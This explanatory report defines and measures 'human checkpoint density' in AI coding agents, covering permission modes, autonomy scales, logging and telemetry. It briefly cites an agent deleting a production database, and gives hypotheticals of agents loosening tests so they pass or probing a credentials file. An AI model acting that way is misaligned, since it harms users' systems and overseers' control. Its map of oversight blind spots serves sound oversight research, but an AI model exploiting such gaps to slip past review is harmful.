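# Defining and measuring human checkpoint density in AI agent workflows

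## How an AI agent runs and where a person can step in

Human checkpoint density measures how often a person gets a real chance to decide something while an AI agent works. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, such as searching files, running commands, filling in web forms or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves any action to its user, an agent edits the file or sends the message itself. The person who set the task may see the action beforehand, afterwards or never.

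"Human checkpoint density" has no standard definition. There is no agreement on what counts as a checkpoint or what to divide the number of checkpoints by, so two careful analysts can report different densities for the same agent. The meaning of "agent" is also unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the inconsistency back to the 1970s and notes that OpenAI now stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. This difference matters little for measuring oversight, because both descriptions cover systems that take a series of steps without a person choosing each one.

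### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. It acts through a harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is one action the agent takes through software, such as running a command or editing a file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, treats the harness as part of the agent because it determines what the model can access, which actions it may take and what traces it leaves.

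The model and the harness work in a cycle, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The harness passes the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness checks each call against its permission rules, runs the calls that pass and returns the results to the model, which then replies again. The cycle stops when the model replies with text alone.

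A turn is the agent's work from a human input until the agent stops or someone stops it. A session is all the turns in one continuous piece of work. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes OpenAI's coding agent, both use "turn" in roughly this sense. But Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code's agent loop uses it to mean a single round trip between model and tools. Anyone comparing two published "per turn" figures has to check which meaning each one uses.

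Some agents also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the job. Each subagent has its own working memory, tools and permissions. Several can run in parallel, and each returns only a summary to the main conversation. A person following the main conversation doesn't see the subagents' tool calls, so a count of tool calls based on that conversation alone will be too low.

### One coding task and five places to step in

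In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of authentication code. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads auth.ts and the matching test file, edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports this in a sentence and stops. It has made five tool calls: two test runs, two file reads and one edit. Anthropic counts four turns, because the calls come in three batches and a text reply follows. In the wider sense there is one turn, since the developer writes once and gets control back once.

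After the opening request, nothing in this run requires a person. There are five places where one could enter.

The earliest point where a person can step in is the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent may read, search and run exploratory commands, but it must present a plan and get approval before it edits any source file. The developer might object then that the tests are wrong and the code is right. This one decision shapes all the later work, but it applies to steps the agent only intends to take, and those may change if the agent learns something partway through.

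While the agent works, the harness can pause it and show the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one tool call before it runs. If the developer refuses, the model receives the rejection in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

Longer jobs can include more milestones. If the developer had asked for repairs across the whole project, they could have told the agent to stop after each module and wait for sign-off before continuing. This is a form of what Zhou and colleagues call post-execution review, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or moves on. In the auth.ts task, the only milestone is the end of the turn.

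The developer can also read the diff, the list of changed lines, before accepting the new code into the project. The agent has already edited the files by then, but those edits can usually be undone. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness copies each file before the agent edits it and can restore the copy. (Anthropic calls these restore points "checkpoints", but they are not human checkpoints, because the harness makes them whether or not anyone is watching.) Restoring files does not undo changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems. A diff doesn't help much with those either, because it lists only changed lines, and a command that sent data to an outside server may not have changed any.

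The log comes last. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine. Someone who reads it after the run can learn exactly what the agent did and tighten the settings for next time, but it is too late to intervene in that run.

The developer can also step in without a request from the agent. Pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call, and a correction typed while the agent works reaches the model within the same turn, as soon as the current calls finish. A count of permission prompts will miss both kinds of intervention.

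### Checkpoint density as a ratio

Checkpoint density sets such occasions against the amount of work the agent did:

checkpoint density = human checkpoints ÷ units of agent work

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person sees some of the agent's work and can change what happens next, though deciding which points qualify takes some judgment. The unit of work used to measure checkpoint density may be a tool call, an hour of working time or a consequential operation, meaning an action that is hard to undo, reaches outside the workspace or could do serious harm.

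Permission settings alone can change checkpoint density substantially, even when the model, task and code stay the same. The auth.ts task shows this if we count only permission prompts and apply the documented behaviour of Claude Code's permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands, which gives three prompts for five tool calls, a density of 0.6. In Accept edits mode, the agent edits files without asking, so two prompts remain and the density is 0.4. If the developer has written a rule that allows the test command in advance, the density falls to 0.2 in Manual mode, with one prompt left, and to zero in Accept edits mode. In Auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions in place of the person, so the density is also zero unless the developer has set a rule that requires a prompt.

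Claude Code now starts in Auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Before version 2.1.283, it did so only on certain subscription plans. A developer on another plan who had been starting in Manual mode could therefore go from a checkpoint density of 0.6 to zero by installing an update. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that autonomy is a setting in the harness, which an operator can change by task, tool or company policy. A density figure therefore describes a particular deployment, and a single figure for "Claude" or "Codex" would mean very little.

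The same task also shows how crude the ratio is. If the developer runs it in Auto mode but approves a plan first and reads the diff afterwards, there are two checkpoints for five tool calls, or 0.4, ignoring any extra file reads during planning. Accept edits mode with nobody reading the diff has the same ratio, although the person there only approved two runs of a test suite and didn't judge the approach or the finished code.

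### Who wants the number

Interest in checkpoint density is growing as agents work for longer between human inputs. Users have limited attention, and AWS's customer guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded. A user who knows the density can at least tell which of these extremes a workflow is closer to.

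Deployers, the organisations that use an agent, have to show others that a person was in charge. AWS advises them to log each approval with a timestamp and the reviewer's identity, as evidence for compliance. Checkpoint density is one way to summarise such a log, provided the reader is also told what was counted.

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. A developer who follows this advice needs to measure how much approval there is before and after the change.

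Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, requires that people be able to override a system's output and stop the system. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, with four triggers: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Neither text sets a rate of human intervention, so an inspector who wanted to compare two companies would have to devise one.

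### Levels of autonomy

Most existing descriptions of oversight are qualitative and sort agents into levels. Lassiter and Bent distinguish three kinds of scale, which grade, respectively, the tasks an agent performs alone, the agent's role towards the user, and the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the most fully developed user-role scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. They illustrate this with a request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, keeping the request, model and tools constant and varying only what the user does.

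| Level and user's role | What the user does in the example | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and finds the sources; the agent suggests search queries and summarises on request | Everything; the agent acts only when the user invokes it |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits a shared plan, keeps the data analysis, delegates the reading | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
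| 3. Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and advises on which literature to pursue | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Supplies credentials and confirms the report's format | Chooses beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off-switch |

Unlike a ratio, the scale shows what kind of say the person has. A consultant tells the agent what the report should achieve, while an approver accepts or rejects a format the agent has already picked.

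It does not set how often the user must decide. This is clearest at level 4, where the user is an approver and writes the list of actions that need approval. Suppose two approvers give the same agent the same request. The agent meets eight login screens during its research, later needs a key for an analysis tool, and finally asks whether the report should have bullet points. An approver who insisted on approving every login decides ten times, while one who handed over the passwords and the key at the start decides only once, about the bullet points.

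An autonomy level may not guarantee any human decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the "user" to be another AI agent, as is common in systems where agents hand work to one another, so a level-4 agent might get all its approvals from software. This is reasonable for a theory of autonomy, but it makes the level a poor measure of human oversight. Their proposed certificates, which an outside body would issue to developers, have a related limit because they cap an agent's autonomy level without setting a minimum number of human decisions within it.

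In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The user logs every involvement. The log contains most of the data needed to calculate checkpoint density, but the test uses it only to assign one of five levels.

### Decisions at defined points

The tenth principle in the companion report by Bengio and colleagues states that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action. Under this principle, human oversight should consist of structured decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Agents that prove reliable can be given looser requirements. Where an agent delegates to subagents, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them should keep oversight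 coherent along the whole chain.

The principle carries some weight because the wider Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics, but it is expert opinion, not an experimental finding. Approving every call in a five-call task like the auth.ts repair is tedious but possible. The claim is about jobs with hundreds of steps, and the report supports it partly with testimony from Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic. The last two told the US standards institute NIST that users who see too many prompts stop reading them. All three companies sell agents and have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. That does not make them wrong, and AWS raises the same concern about fatigue in its guidance, but it is a reason to measure what reviewers actually catch.

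Bengio and colleagues also use "defined intervention points" broadly, to include approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. An approval is easy to count because it is an event with a time and an outcome, but monitoring is harder to count. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" in which a person must actively supervise while the agent is on a sensitive site such as an email account. Ten minutes of watch mode might count as one checkpoint, dozens, or none if the person looked away, and the principle has no rule for deciding which.

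## Deciding what counts as a human checkpoint

Anyone who counts human checkpoints needs a rule that settles cases like watch mode and also works for a click on "approve" or a long code review. An occasion counts as a human checkpoint if it passes four tests:

1. Attention: a person actually attends to it.
2. Information: that person sees enough to judge what the agent did or is about to do.
3. Control: their decision can change the outcome.
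4. Timing: the decision comes before the action takes effect, or while someone can still undo it.

Attention is the hardest to verify, especially once prompt fatigue sets in, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate doesn't prove that they approve blindly, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company notes. But a logged click looks the same whether or not the person read the command. A workable minimum for counting a checkpoint is a response from an identifiable person. Determining whether such responses stop bad actions requires an experiment.

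Even a careful reviewer may have too little information. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that operate browsers, desktops and other live software, points out that a single checkbox or command argument can have very large consequences, and that part of the software's state may be hidden or out of date. If a permission prompt for running a script doesn't show the script's contents, the reviewer has little more than a file name to judge by. The test also depends on the reviewer's skills, since a project manager who can't read code may scroll through an entire diff and be no better able to judge it.

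A person who understands the action may still be unable to change it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". For example, an operator may have a button that halts a data migration but not know whether a half-finished migration is worse than a faulty one.

Whether a review comes in time depends on the action as well as the reviewer. A developer who notices a bad edit an hour later can still restore the file, but nobody can recall a refund notice after the customer has read it.

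The tests apply to each occasion separately, so a permission prompt passes if a developer reads and answers it, but not if a script answers the identical prompt.

### Five kinds of checkpoint under the four tests

The five places where the developer could step into the auth.ts repair do unevenly on these tests.

| Checkpoint | Attention | Information | Control | Timing | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
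| Plan approval | Likely; it comes once, at the start | The approach, not the exact calls | Can redirect all the later work | Before any edit | Yes |
| Permission prompt | Weakens as prompts pile up | One call, often without its context | Can refuse that call | Before the call runs | Yes |
| Milestone sign-off | Likely if milestones are few | The finished work on one part | Can send the part back or stop the job | Before the next part, after the actions in this one | Yes |
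| Diff review | Varies with the length of the diff | Changed lines only | Can reject the changes | After the edits, before the project accepts them | No, though the merge may |
| Log inspection | Only if someone opens the log | Nearly every action | None over that run | Usually too late | No |

Plan approval can catch a wrong approach. If the agent proposes to make failing tests pass by loosening them, the developer can object before it changes any files. But a plan approver cannot see a wrong argument in a later command. For example, the plan may correctly include the step "run the tests", but the agent may then run them against the live customer database instead of the test copy. Some of the information the approver needs isn't available when they review the plan. Chen and colleagues explain that permission requests can appear after the agent has formed its plan, and that the state of a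 tool may become visible only after a call has succeeded.

If a permission prompt displays the full command, an attentive developer could see that it targets the wrong database and refuse the call. Prompts are weaker against harm that builds up over several calls. Three small edits to auth.ts may each look reasonable but together let expired passwords through. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent design and evaluation, notes that a plan can violate policy even if every step is safe on its own. Delay also weakens prompts, because the file or web page may change between the person's approval and the agent's action.

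Milestone sign-off is good for catching mistakes that show only in finished work. For example, a developer who tries the repaired login module may find that it logs users out every minute, even though all its tests pass. The developer can then have it fixed before the agent builds three more modules on top of it. Sign-off comes too late to prevent irreversible actions the agent takes while working on the module, such as emailing every user to ask them to reset their password.

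A developer reviewing the diff may notice that the agent deleted a security check the tests never covered, but the diff won't show the mass email.

Log inspection normally fails the control and timing tests for the run in question, so it isn't a checkpoint. It can still uncover errors that nobody noticed during the run. For example, a developer might learn that the agent tried to open a credentials file in six separate sessions, and block access to that file. If someone reads the log before the changes are merged and can still reject them, the inspection passes the tests and counts as a late review.

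### Blocking and non-blocking checkpoints

At a blocking checkpoint, the agent waits for the person's decision, while at a non-blocking checkpoint it carries on unless the person steps in. The difference matters most when nobody responds, because the action then goes ahead only if the checkpoint is non-blocking.

Lassiter and Bent reproduce an OECD scale that makes the same distinction. A "human-in-the-loop" system proceeds only if a person approves, while a "human-on-the-loop" system acts on its own unless a person stops it. A combined count doesn't show how much of the oversight depends on someone being present and quick enough to intervene. Non-blocking checkpoints aren't always weaker, though, because a developer who follows a run closely may stop a bad sequence of calls that no single prompt would have exposed.

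A checkpoint enforced by the harness holds whatever the model does, but one that exists only in an instruction file depends on the model following the instruction, as Wang, Li and Tian point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### Borderline cases

Agents often stop to ask the user something, and such a stop counts as a checkpoint if the answer decides what happens next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, gives an idea of how often the answer does. The researchers had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns by the reason for stopping. The last column of the table shows how the four tests apply to the most common reasons.

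| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Does the stop count? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Yes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Only if the user also redirects the work |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes, because the answer sets the goal |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Yes, because the user can refuse |
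| To get approval before acting | 11% | Yes |

The four reasons that count as checkpoints add up to 71%. A user who runs a test and pastes in the result hasn't made a decision, so the 21% doesn't count unless the user does more. These percentages come from Claude's own classification, and the list of reasons isn't exhaustive. Analysts should also watch for double counting, since an approval in plan mode may appear in the data as a choice between approaches.

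Leaving out the agent's questions would distort the count, and the omission would be largest on complex tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

A user's interruption counts as both a checkpoint and an intervention, because the person saw something and changed the course. But users interrupt for different reasons. In a matching sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed the requirements in 5%. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users also stopped Claude because they had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Only the corrections and changed requirements, 37% together, clearly show someone redirecting the work,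 so recording the reason for an interruption is useful where possible.

Watching live without acting doesn't count as a checkpoint, however long it lasts, because it leaves no event to record and no evidence that the person was looking at the moment that mattered. Ten minutes of Operator's watch mode adds zero checkpoints, though an analyst can list it separately as ten minutes of supervised time. This rule is unfair to a supervisor who watches closely and rightly does nothing, but counting every action on a monitored screen would be worse, because it would add checkpoints even when nobody was there.

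A standing allow-rule, such as permission to run the test command without asking, counts at most once, when the person grants it. Nobody sees the later calls, so they fail the attention test. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in production and found approval prompts in 15 of them and configurable boundaries in 16. They argue that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no system had a principled way to narrow it again. To illustrate the danger, they cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. They attribute it to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

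An approval request that defaults to "yes" when it times out works like a non-blocking checkpoint, even though it looks like a blocking one. It counts as a human checkpoint only if a person answers before the deadline. If nobody answers and the action runs, the log should show an expired request instead of an approval. A timeout that defaults to "no" isn't a human checkpoint either, although it is much safer.

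An automated reviewer is not a human checkpoint, however accurate it is. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may be a good reason to use auto mode, but a company that counted the classifier's decisions as human decisions could no longer tell how often a person decided anything. A call that the classifier refers to a person counts as a human checkpoint if the person answers.

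### Opportunities and interventions

The four tests identify opportunities to decide. An intervention is an opportunity that the person uses to change the agent's course by rejecting, editing, redirecting or stopping its work. In Manual mode, the auth.ts repair gives the developer three prompts. If they read and approve all three, they have had three opportunities and made no interventions. A count of zero could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that the developer missed them.

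Published metrics often blur this distinction. The "human intervention rate" that Lassiter and Bent list in their 2026 compendium of agent metrics comes from *AI Agent Systems*, which defines it as how often a supervisor must step in through manual approval, correction or rollback. An approval that changes nothing therefore counts as an intervention. The survey gives one formula per task and one per step:

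intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ N

interventions per step = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N)

N is the number of tasks and T is the number of steps in each, but *AI Agent Systems* doesn't define h or H. If h is a yes-or-no mark for each task, the intervention rate is the share of tasks with any intervention. If h is a count, the rate is the average number of interventions per task. A task with forty approvals would add 1 to the total if h is a yes-or-no mark and 40 if it is a count.

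Other researchers use almost the same name for different quantities. The definition of "user intervention rate" in *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve from task to task, lists manual corrections, rollbacks and interventions started by the user, but not approvals. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, the "human intervention rate" is the share of all steps that humans contribute. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses "intervention" for human approvals of actions that break a security policy.

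The auth.ts repair in Manual mode, with all three prompts approved and no other human input after the request, gives these results if each tool call and each approval is one step:

| Definition | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change of course | Rejections, edits, redirections, stops | 0 |
| *AI Agent Systems*, per step | Approvals, corrections, rollbacks | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| *SEA-Eval* | Corrections, rollbacks, user-initiated interventions | 0 |
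| *HAS-Bench* | Human steps as a share of all steps | 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.38 |

The AI companies' own figures are harder to interpret because their reports do not define the key term. Anthropic states that the average number of "human interventions" per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help if "interventions" means corrections, but if the term includes approvals, staff may simply have written more rules allowing the agent to act without asking.

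OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports interventions in work by its in-house research agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved one or more interventions. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents still need a lot of human steering, which suggests that "intervention" refers to corrections more than routine approvals. But the figure can't give a density, because it counts a task with a single hint the same as one that a researcher corrected twenty times.

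Anthropic also reports "human involvement" in tool calls made through its API, which outside developers use to build on its models. This category is broader than opportunities or interventions. Claude reads each call in context and judges whether a person is involved in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when the transcript contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating or analysing. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as an upper bound. It also acknowledges that customers may review the work later, outside its view, so the bound can apply only to involvement visible in the transcript.

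### The same data with opposite trends

The choice of definition can reverse a finding, such as whether checkpoint density falls or rises with user experience when checkpoints are counted as manual approvals or as interruptions. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, with no manual approval. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

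Human oversight falls when measured by approvals, since the share of sessions outside full auto-approve drops from about 80% to under 60%, but it rises by four-fifths when measured by interruptions. That rise is four extra interruptions per hundred turns, which can fairly be called a small change, although the rate has nearly doubled. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same study under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

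Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the higher interruption rate is a sign of active monitoring.

That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes in a footnote that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Its data offer some support for this, since users interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users aren't watching more closely.

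Anthropic also concedes that product defaults may explain part of the shift. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the settings, so some new users may have been approving actions only because they hadn't found the alternative. The default could also affect the interruption figures. A new user who refuses a permission prompt intervenes just as much as an experienced user who presses escape. If the interruption rate excludes refusals, it could rise when users switch to auto-approve, even if they correct the agent no more often than before.

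Selection could also explain the pattern, since heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. A fairer test of active monitoring would follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty and under the same permission settings, and count refusals together with interruptions.

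Auto mode is now the default, so many new users start without the routine approvals that earlier users had to turn off. A drop in approvals after that change would be weak evidence of how closely people were watching.

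## Recording checkpoints and agent actions

Logging every tool call and every human decision, rather than keeping only a total, lets an analyst recalculate checkpoint density under any definition without collecting the data again. For example, the analyst can calculate it with or without approvals.

### One agent run under two set-ups

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent replaces an online shop's billing system. It makes 400 tool calls in 200 minutes of work, not counting time spent waiting for a person. Most calls read files, edit code or run tests, but the run also includes 12 consequential operations, such as changing the live customer database, deploying the new payment service and emailing customers. The twelfth is merging the finished code into the main project.

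In Set-up A, the developer approves a plan at minute 0. The harness then asks permission for any shell command that isn't on the developer's allow-list. This produces 24 prompts, evenly spaced up to minute 110, when the developer gets tired of them and switches to Auto mode. The next checkpoint is the diff review at minute 200, just before the merge. Two of the prompts concern consequential operations and the diff review covers the merge, so a person sees three of the 12 consequential operations in time to stop them. The other nine run because the allow-list covers them or because the classifier lets them through after minute 110.

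In Set-up B, the agent does the same work, but the company has listed operations that always need approval. The harness lets routine calls run but stops at a blocking checkpoint, called a gate, before each operation on the list. There are eight gates, each for one operation. The same plan approval and diff review bring the total to ten checkpoints, evenly spaced about 22 minutes apart. A person sees nine of the 12 operations in time, eight at the gates plus the merge. The other three happen inside a data-migration script that matches nothing on the list.

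| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 400 | 400 |
| Agent working time | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Consequential operations | 12 | 12 |
| Plan approval | Minute 0 | Minute 0 |
| Checkpoints during the work | 24 permission prompts, about 4.6 minutes apart, the last at minute 110 | 8 gates, about 22 minutes apart |
| Diff review before the merge | Minute 200 | Minute 200 |
| Total checkpoints | 26 | 10 |
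| Consequential operations a person sees in time | 3 | 9 |

Approving the plan doesn't count as seeing an operation in either set-up, because the plan doesn't show the exact calls.

### What the log should contain

The log needs one row for each tool call and one for each human decision that isn't tied to a call. Five rows from Set-up A might look like this:

| Minute | Agent | Action | Who or what decided | What the person saw | Decision and latency | Consequential? |
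|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main | Begin work on the plan | Developer | The plan | Approved after 8 minutes | No |
| 22.9 | Main | Change a table in the live database | Developer | The full command | Approved after 40 seconds | Yes |
| 23.1 | Main | Edit a billing file | Standing rule | Nothing | Allowed at once | No |
| 133 | Subagent 2, started by Main | Deploy the payment service | Classifier | Nothing | Allowed after 1 second | Yes |
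| 200 | Main | Merge the code | Developer | The diff | Approved after 25 minutes | Yes |

Without the "who or what decided" column, all five rows would read "approved", and the deployment at minute 133 would look as well supervised as the database change. Readers need the next column to judge whether the person had enough information.

Latency, the time between the request and the answer, is useful mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves a fifty-line script after one second can't have read it. A latency of forty minutes may only mean that the developer was at lunch.

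The analyst should decide before the run which kinds of operation are consequential. Anyone who labels them afterwards already knows which ones a person reviewed, and may be tempted to leave out the unreviewed ones.

### What coding agents export

Claude Code can send events to a company's own server through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The most useful event for recording checkpoints is the tool decision event, which Claude Code logs whenever a person, a rule or a classifier accepts or rejects a tool call. The table compares the fields above with Anthropic's monitoring documentation.

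| Field | What Claude Code exports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A timestamp on every event | Nothing important |
| Agent and parent agent | An ID for each, from version 2.1.310 | Both IDs in older versions |
| Tool call | The tool's name and an ID for the call | Commands and arguments, unless the company turns them on |
| Who or what decided | A "source" value and, from version 2.1.301, the classifier's verdict | The rule or setting that decided an automatic call |
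| What the person saw | Nothing | The text on the screen |
| Decision | Accept or reject | The person's reasons |
| Latency | Time spent waiting for a permission decision, in a beta feature that is off by default | Latency in the decision event itself |
| Consequential or not | Nothing | The label, which the company has to add |

Four source values refer to a person: one for a single approval or a grant for the session, one for "don't ask again", one for a refusal and one for dismissing the prompt without answering. A fifth, "hook", means a script supplied by the company returned the decision. If that script forwards requests to a manager and waits for a reply, the manager makes the decision, but the log shows only "hook".

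The sixth value, "config", covers almost everything else. Claude Code uses it for allow-rules, company policy, the permission mode, the classifier, tools that are always safe and calls already covered by a session grant. It also uses "config" when the permission request fails. Before version 2.1.216, it logged those failures as refusals by the user, so a company's recorded refusals could fall after an upgrade even if its developers behaved the same way.

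By default, the events also leave out much of what an analyst needs to label operations. For example, calls to outside services the user has connected all appear as "mcp_tool", so sending an email looks the same as reading a calendar. The detailed setting fixes this, but Anthropic warns that the extra detail can contain the same sensitive content as the session.

OpenAI's Codex exports less detail about the decision. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, its tool decision event shows whether the call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a change to the Codex code in March 2026, gave those approvals their own source value. Logs from older versions may not distinguish them from other approvals,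 so analysts should check the version before counting.

Both companies leave this export off by default, so an organization that wants to measure density has to turn it on before the run. The local transcripts are only a partial substitute, because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. Anthropic also warns that the transcript format changes between versions, which can break any program that reads the files.

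A company can add some of the missing fields itself. Claude Code can run a hook before and after nearly every tool call, and according to Anthropic, the hook receives data about the call. A hook could compare each call with the company's list of consequential operations and record the resulting label under the call ID used in the exported events, but it can't record whether the developer read the prompt.

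### From the log to the counts

These steps turn the log into the numbers that the density measures need:

1. List every session in the period, including those with no approvals, and join any session IDs that belong to one piece of work.
2. Count the tool calls that ran, across the main agent and all subagents. List refused calls separately.
3. Add up the agent's working time, leaving out time spent waiting for a person.
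4. Mark the consequential operations, using the list written beforehand.
5. Collect the human decisions: answers to prompts, plan approvals, answers to the agent's questions, interruptions and reviews in other software. Keep those that pass the four tests for a checkpoint, and count each decision once.
6. For each consequential operation, check whether a person saw it in time to stop it.

For Set-up A, the results are 400 calls, 200 minutes, 12 consequential operations, 26 checkpoints and 3 operations seen in time. Steps 4 and 5 involve judgment, so it is worth having two people label the same sample and compare answers. A model can label much faster, but it also makes errors.

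Claude Code's data can cause errors in some of the steps. In step 1, clearing the conversation starts a new session ID even if the developer continues the same job. In step 5, plan approvals and answers to the agent's questions appear as tool calls named ExitPlanMode and AskUserQuestion, so a search for shell commands and file edits will miss them. The number of "user prompt" events is not a reliable count of human messages, because Claude Code also logs these events for turns it starts itself.

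Interruptions are harder to identify from recorded data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub data, reports that it could not distinguish between a person interrupting a run and a person adding more context. An analyst who needs that distinction would have to read the transcripts or ask the developers.

### Cases that distort the counts

A single tool call can contain many operations. In Set-up B, the migration script is one call, but it carries out three consequential operations that nobody sees. The log should count it as one tool call and list the three operations separately. A reasonable rule for counting operations is to treat the same action on a list of targets as one operation. Under this rule, emailing 5,000 customers is one operation, while deleting old records and then emailing customers is two.

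The agent's log alone won't show these operations, but the company can look for them in the database or mail server logs. If tracing is on, Claude Code also passes each shell command an identifier for the current trace, and a script written to use that identifier can report its own steps under the call that started the script. This works well for scripts that the company maintains, but less well for scripts that the agent has just written.

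One approval can also cover many calls. Suppose a developer approves a file edit for the rest of the session and the agent then edits files 59 more times. In its interactive command-line version, Claude Code logs one approval by the user and 59 "config" decisions, which correctly gives one checkpoint. Applications built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, log the same events as 60 approvals by the user. Anthropic states that Cowork, which runs agent tasks in the Claude desktop app, follows the SDK's rules. A company that used the same query for command-line Claude Code and Cowork could report far more human oversight in Cowork even if developers clicked equally often in both. It is safer to record the click where the application shows the prompt.

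The analyst can recover the subagent calls that are missing from the main conversation. When a subagent finishes, Claude Code logs the total number of tool calls the subagent made, which the analyst can check against the count from individual events. The totals may differ slightly if the subagent attempted calls that the harness refused. A subagent's permission mode may also differ from the session's.

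Parallel subagents also complicate measuring time. Two subagents working side by side for ten minutes use ten minutes of clock time and twenty agent-minutes. Clock time is better for measuring how long a person was absent, and the 200 minutes in the example are clock time.

Working time should exclude time spent waiting for a person. Suppose the developer in Set-up A spends 8 minutes on the plan, 25 minutes on the diff and an average of 30 seconds on each of the 24 prompts. The job lasts 245 minutes from start to finish, of which 200 are working time. If the analyst divided by 245, the density would fall whenever the developer read more carefully, which would discourage careful reading.

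Waiting for other software is less clear-cut. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that only checked on something every ten minutes. Jellyfish Research therefore distinguishes "wall minutes", which include idle gaps, from "active minutes", in which Claude Code did something. Analysts should report such waits separately, since a three-hour wait may need no supervision, but the agent could act at any moment during it.

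A dataset built from approval events omits every run in which nobody approved anything, so its average checkpoint density will be too high. The procedure therefore starts with a list of sessions. Samples of individual tool calls have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its API one at a time because it had no reliable way to group requests into sessions. That method can estimate how many calls involve a person, but not how many runs go from start to finish without one.

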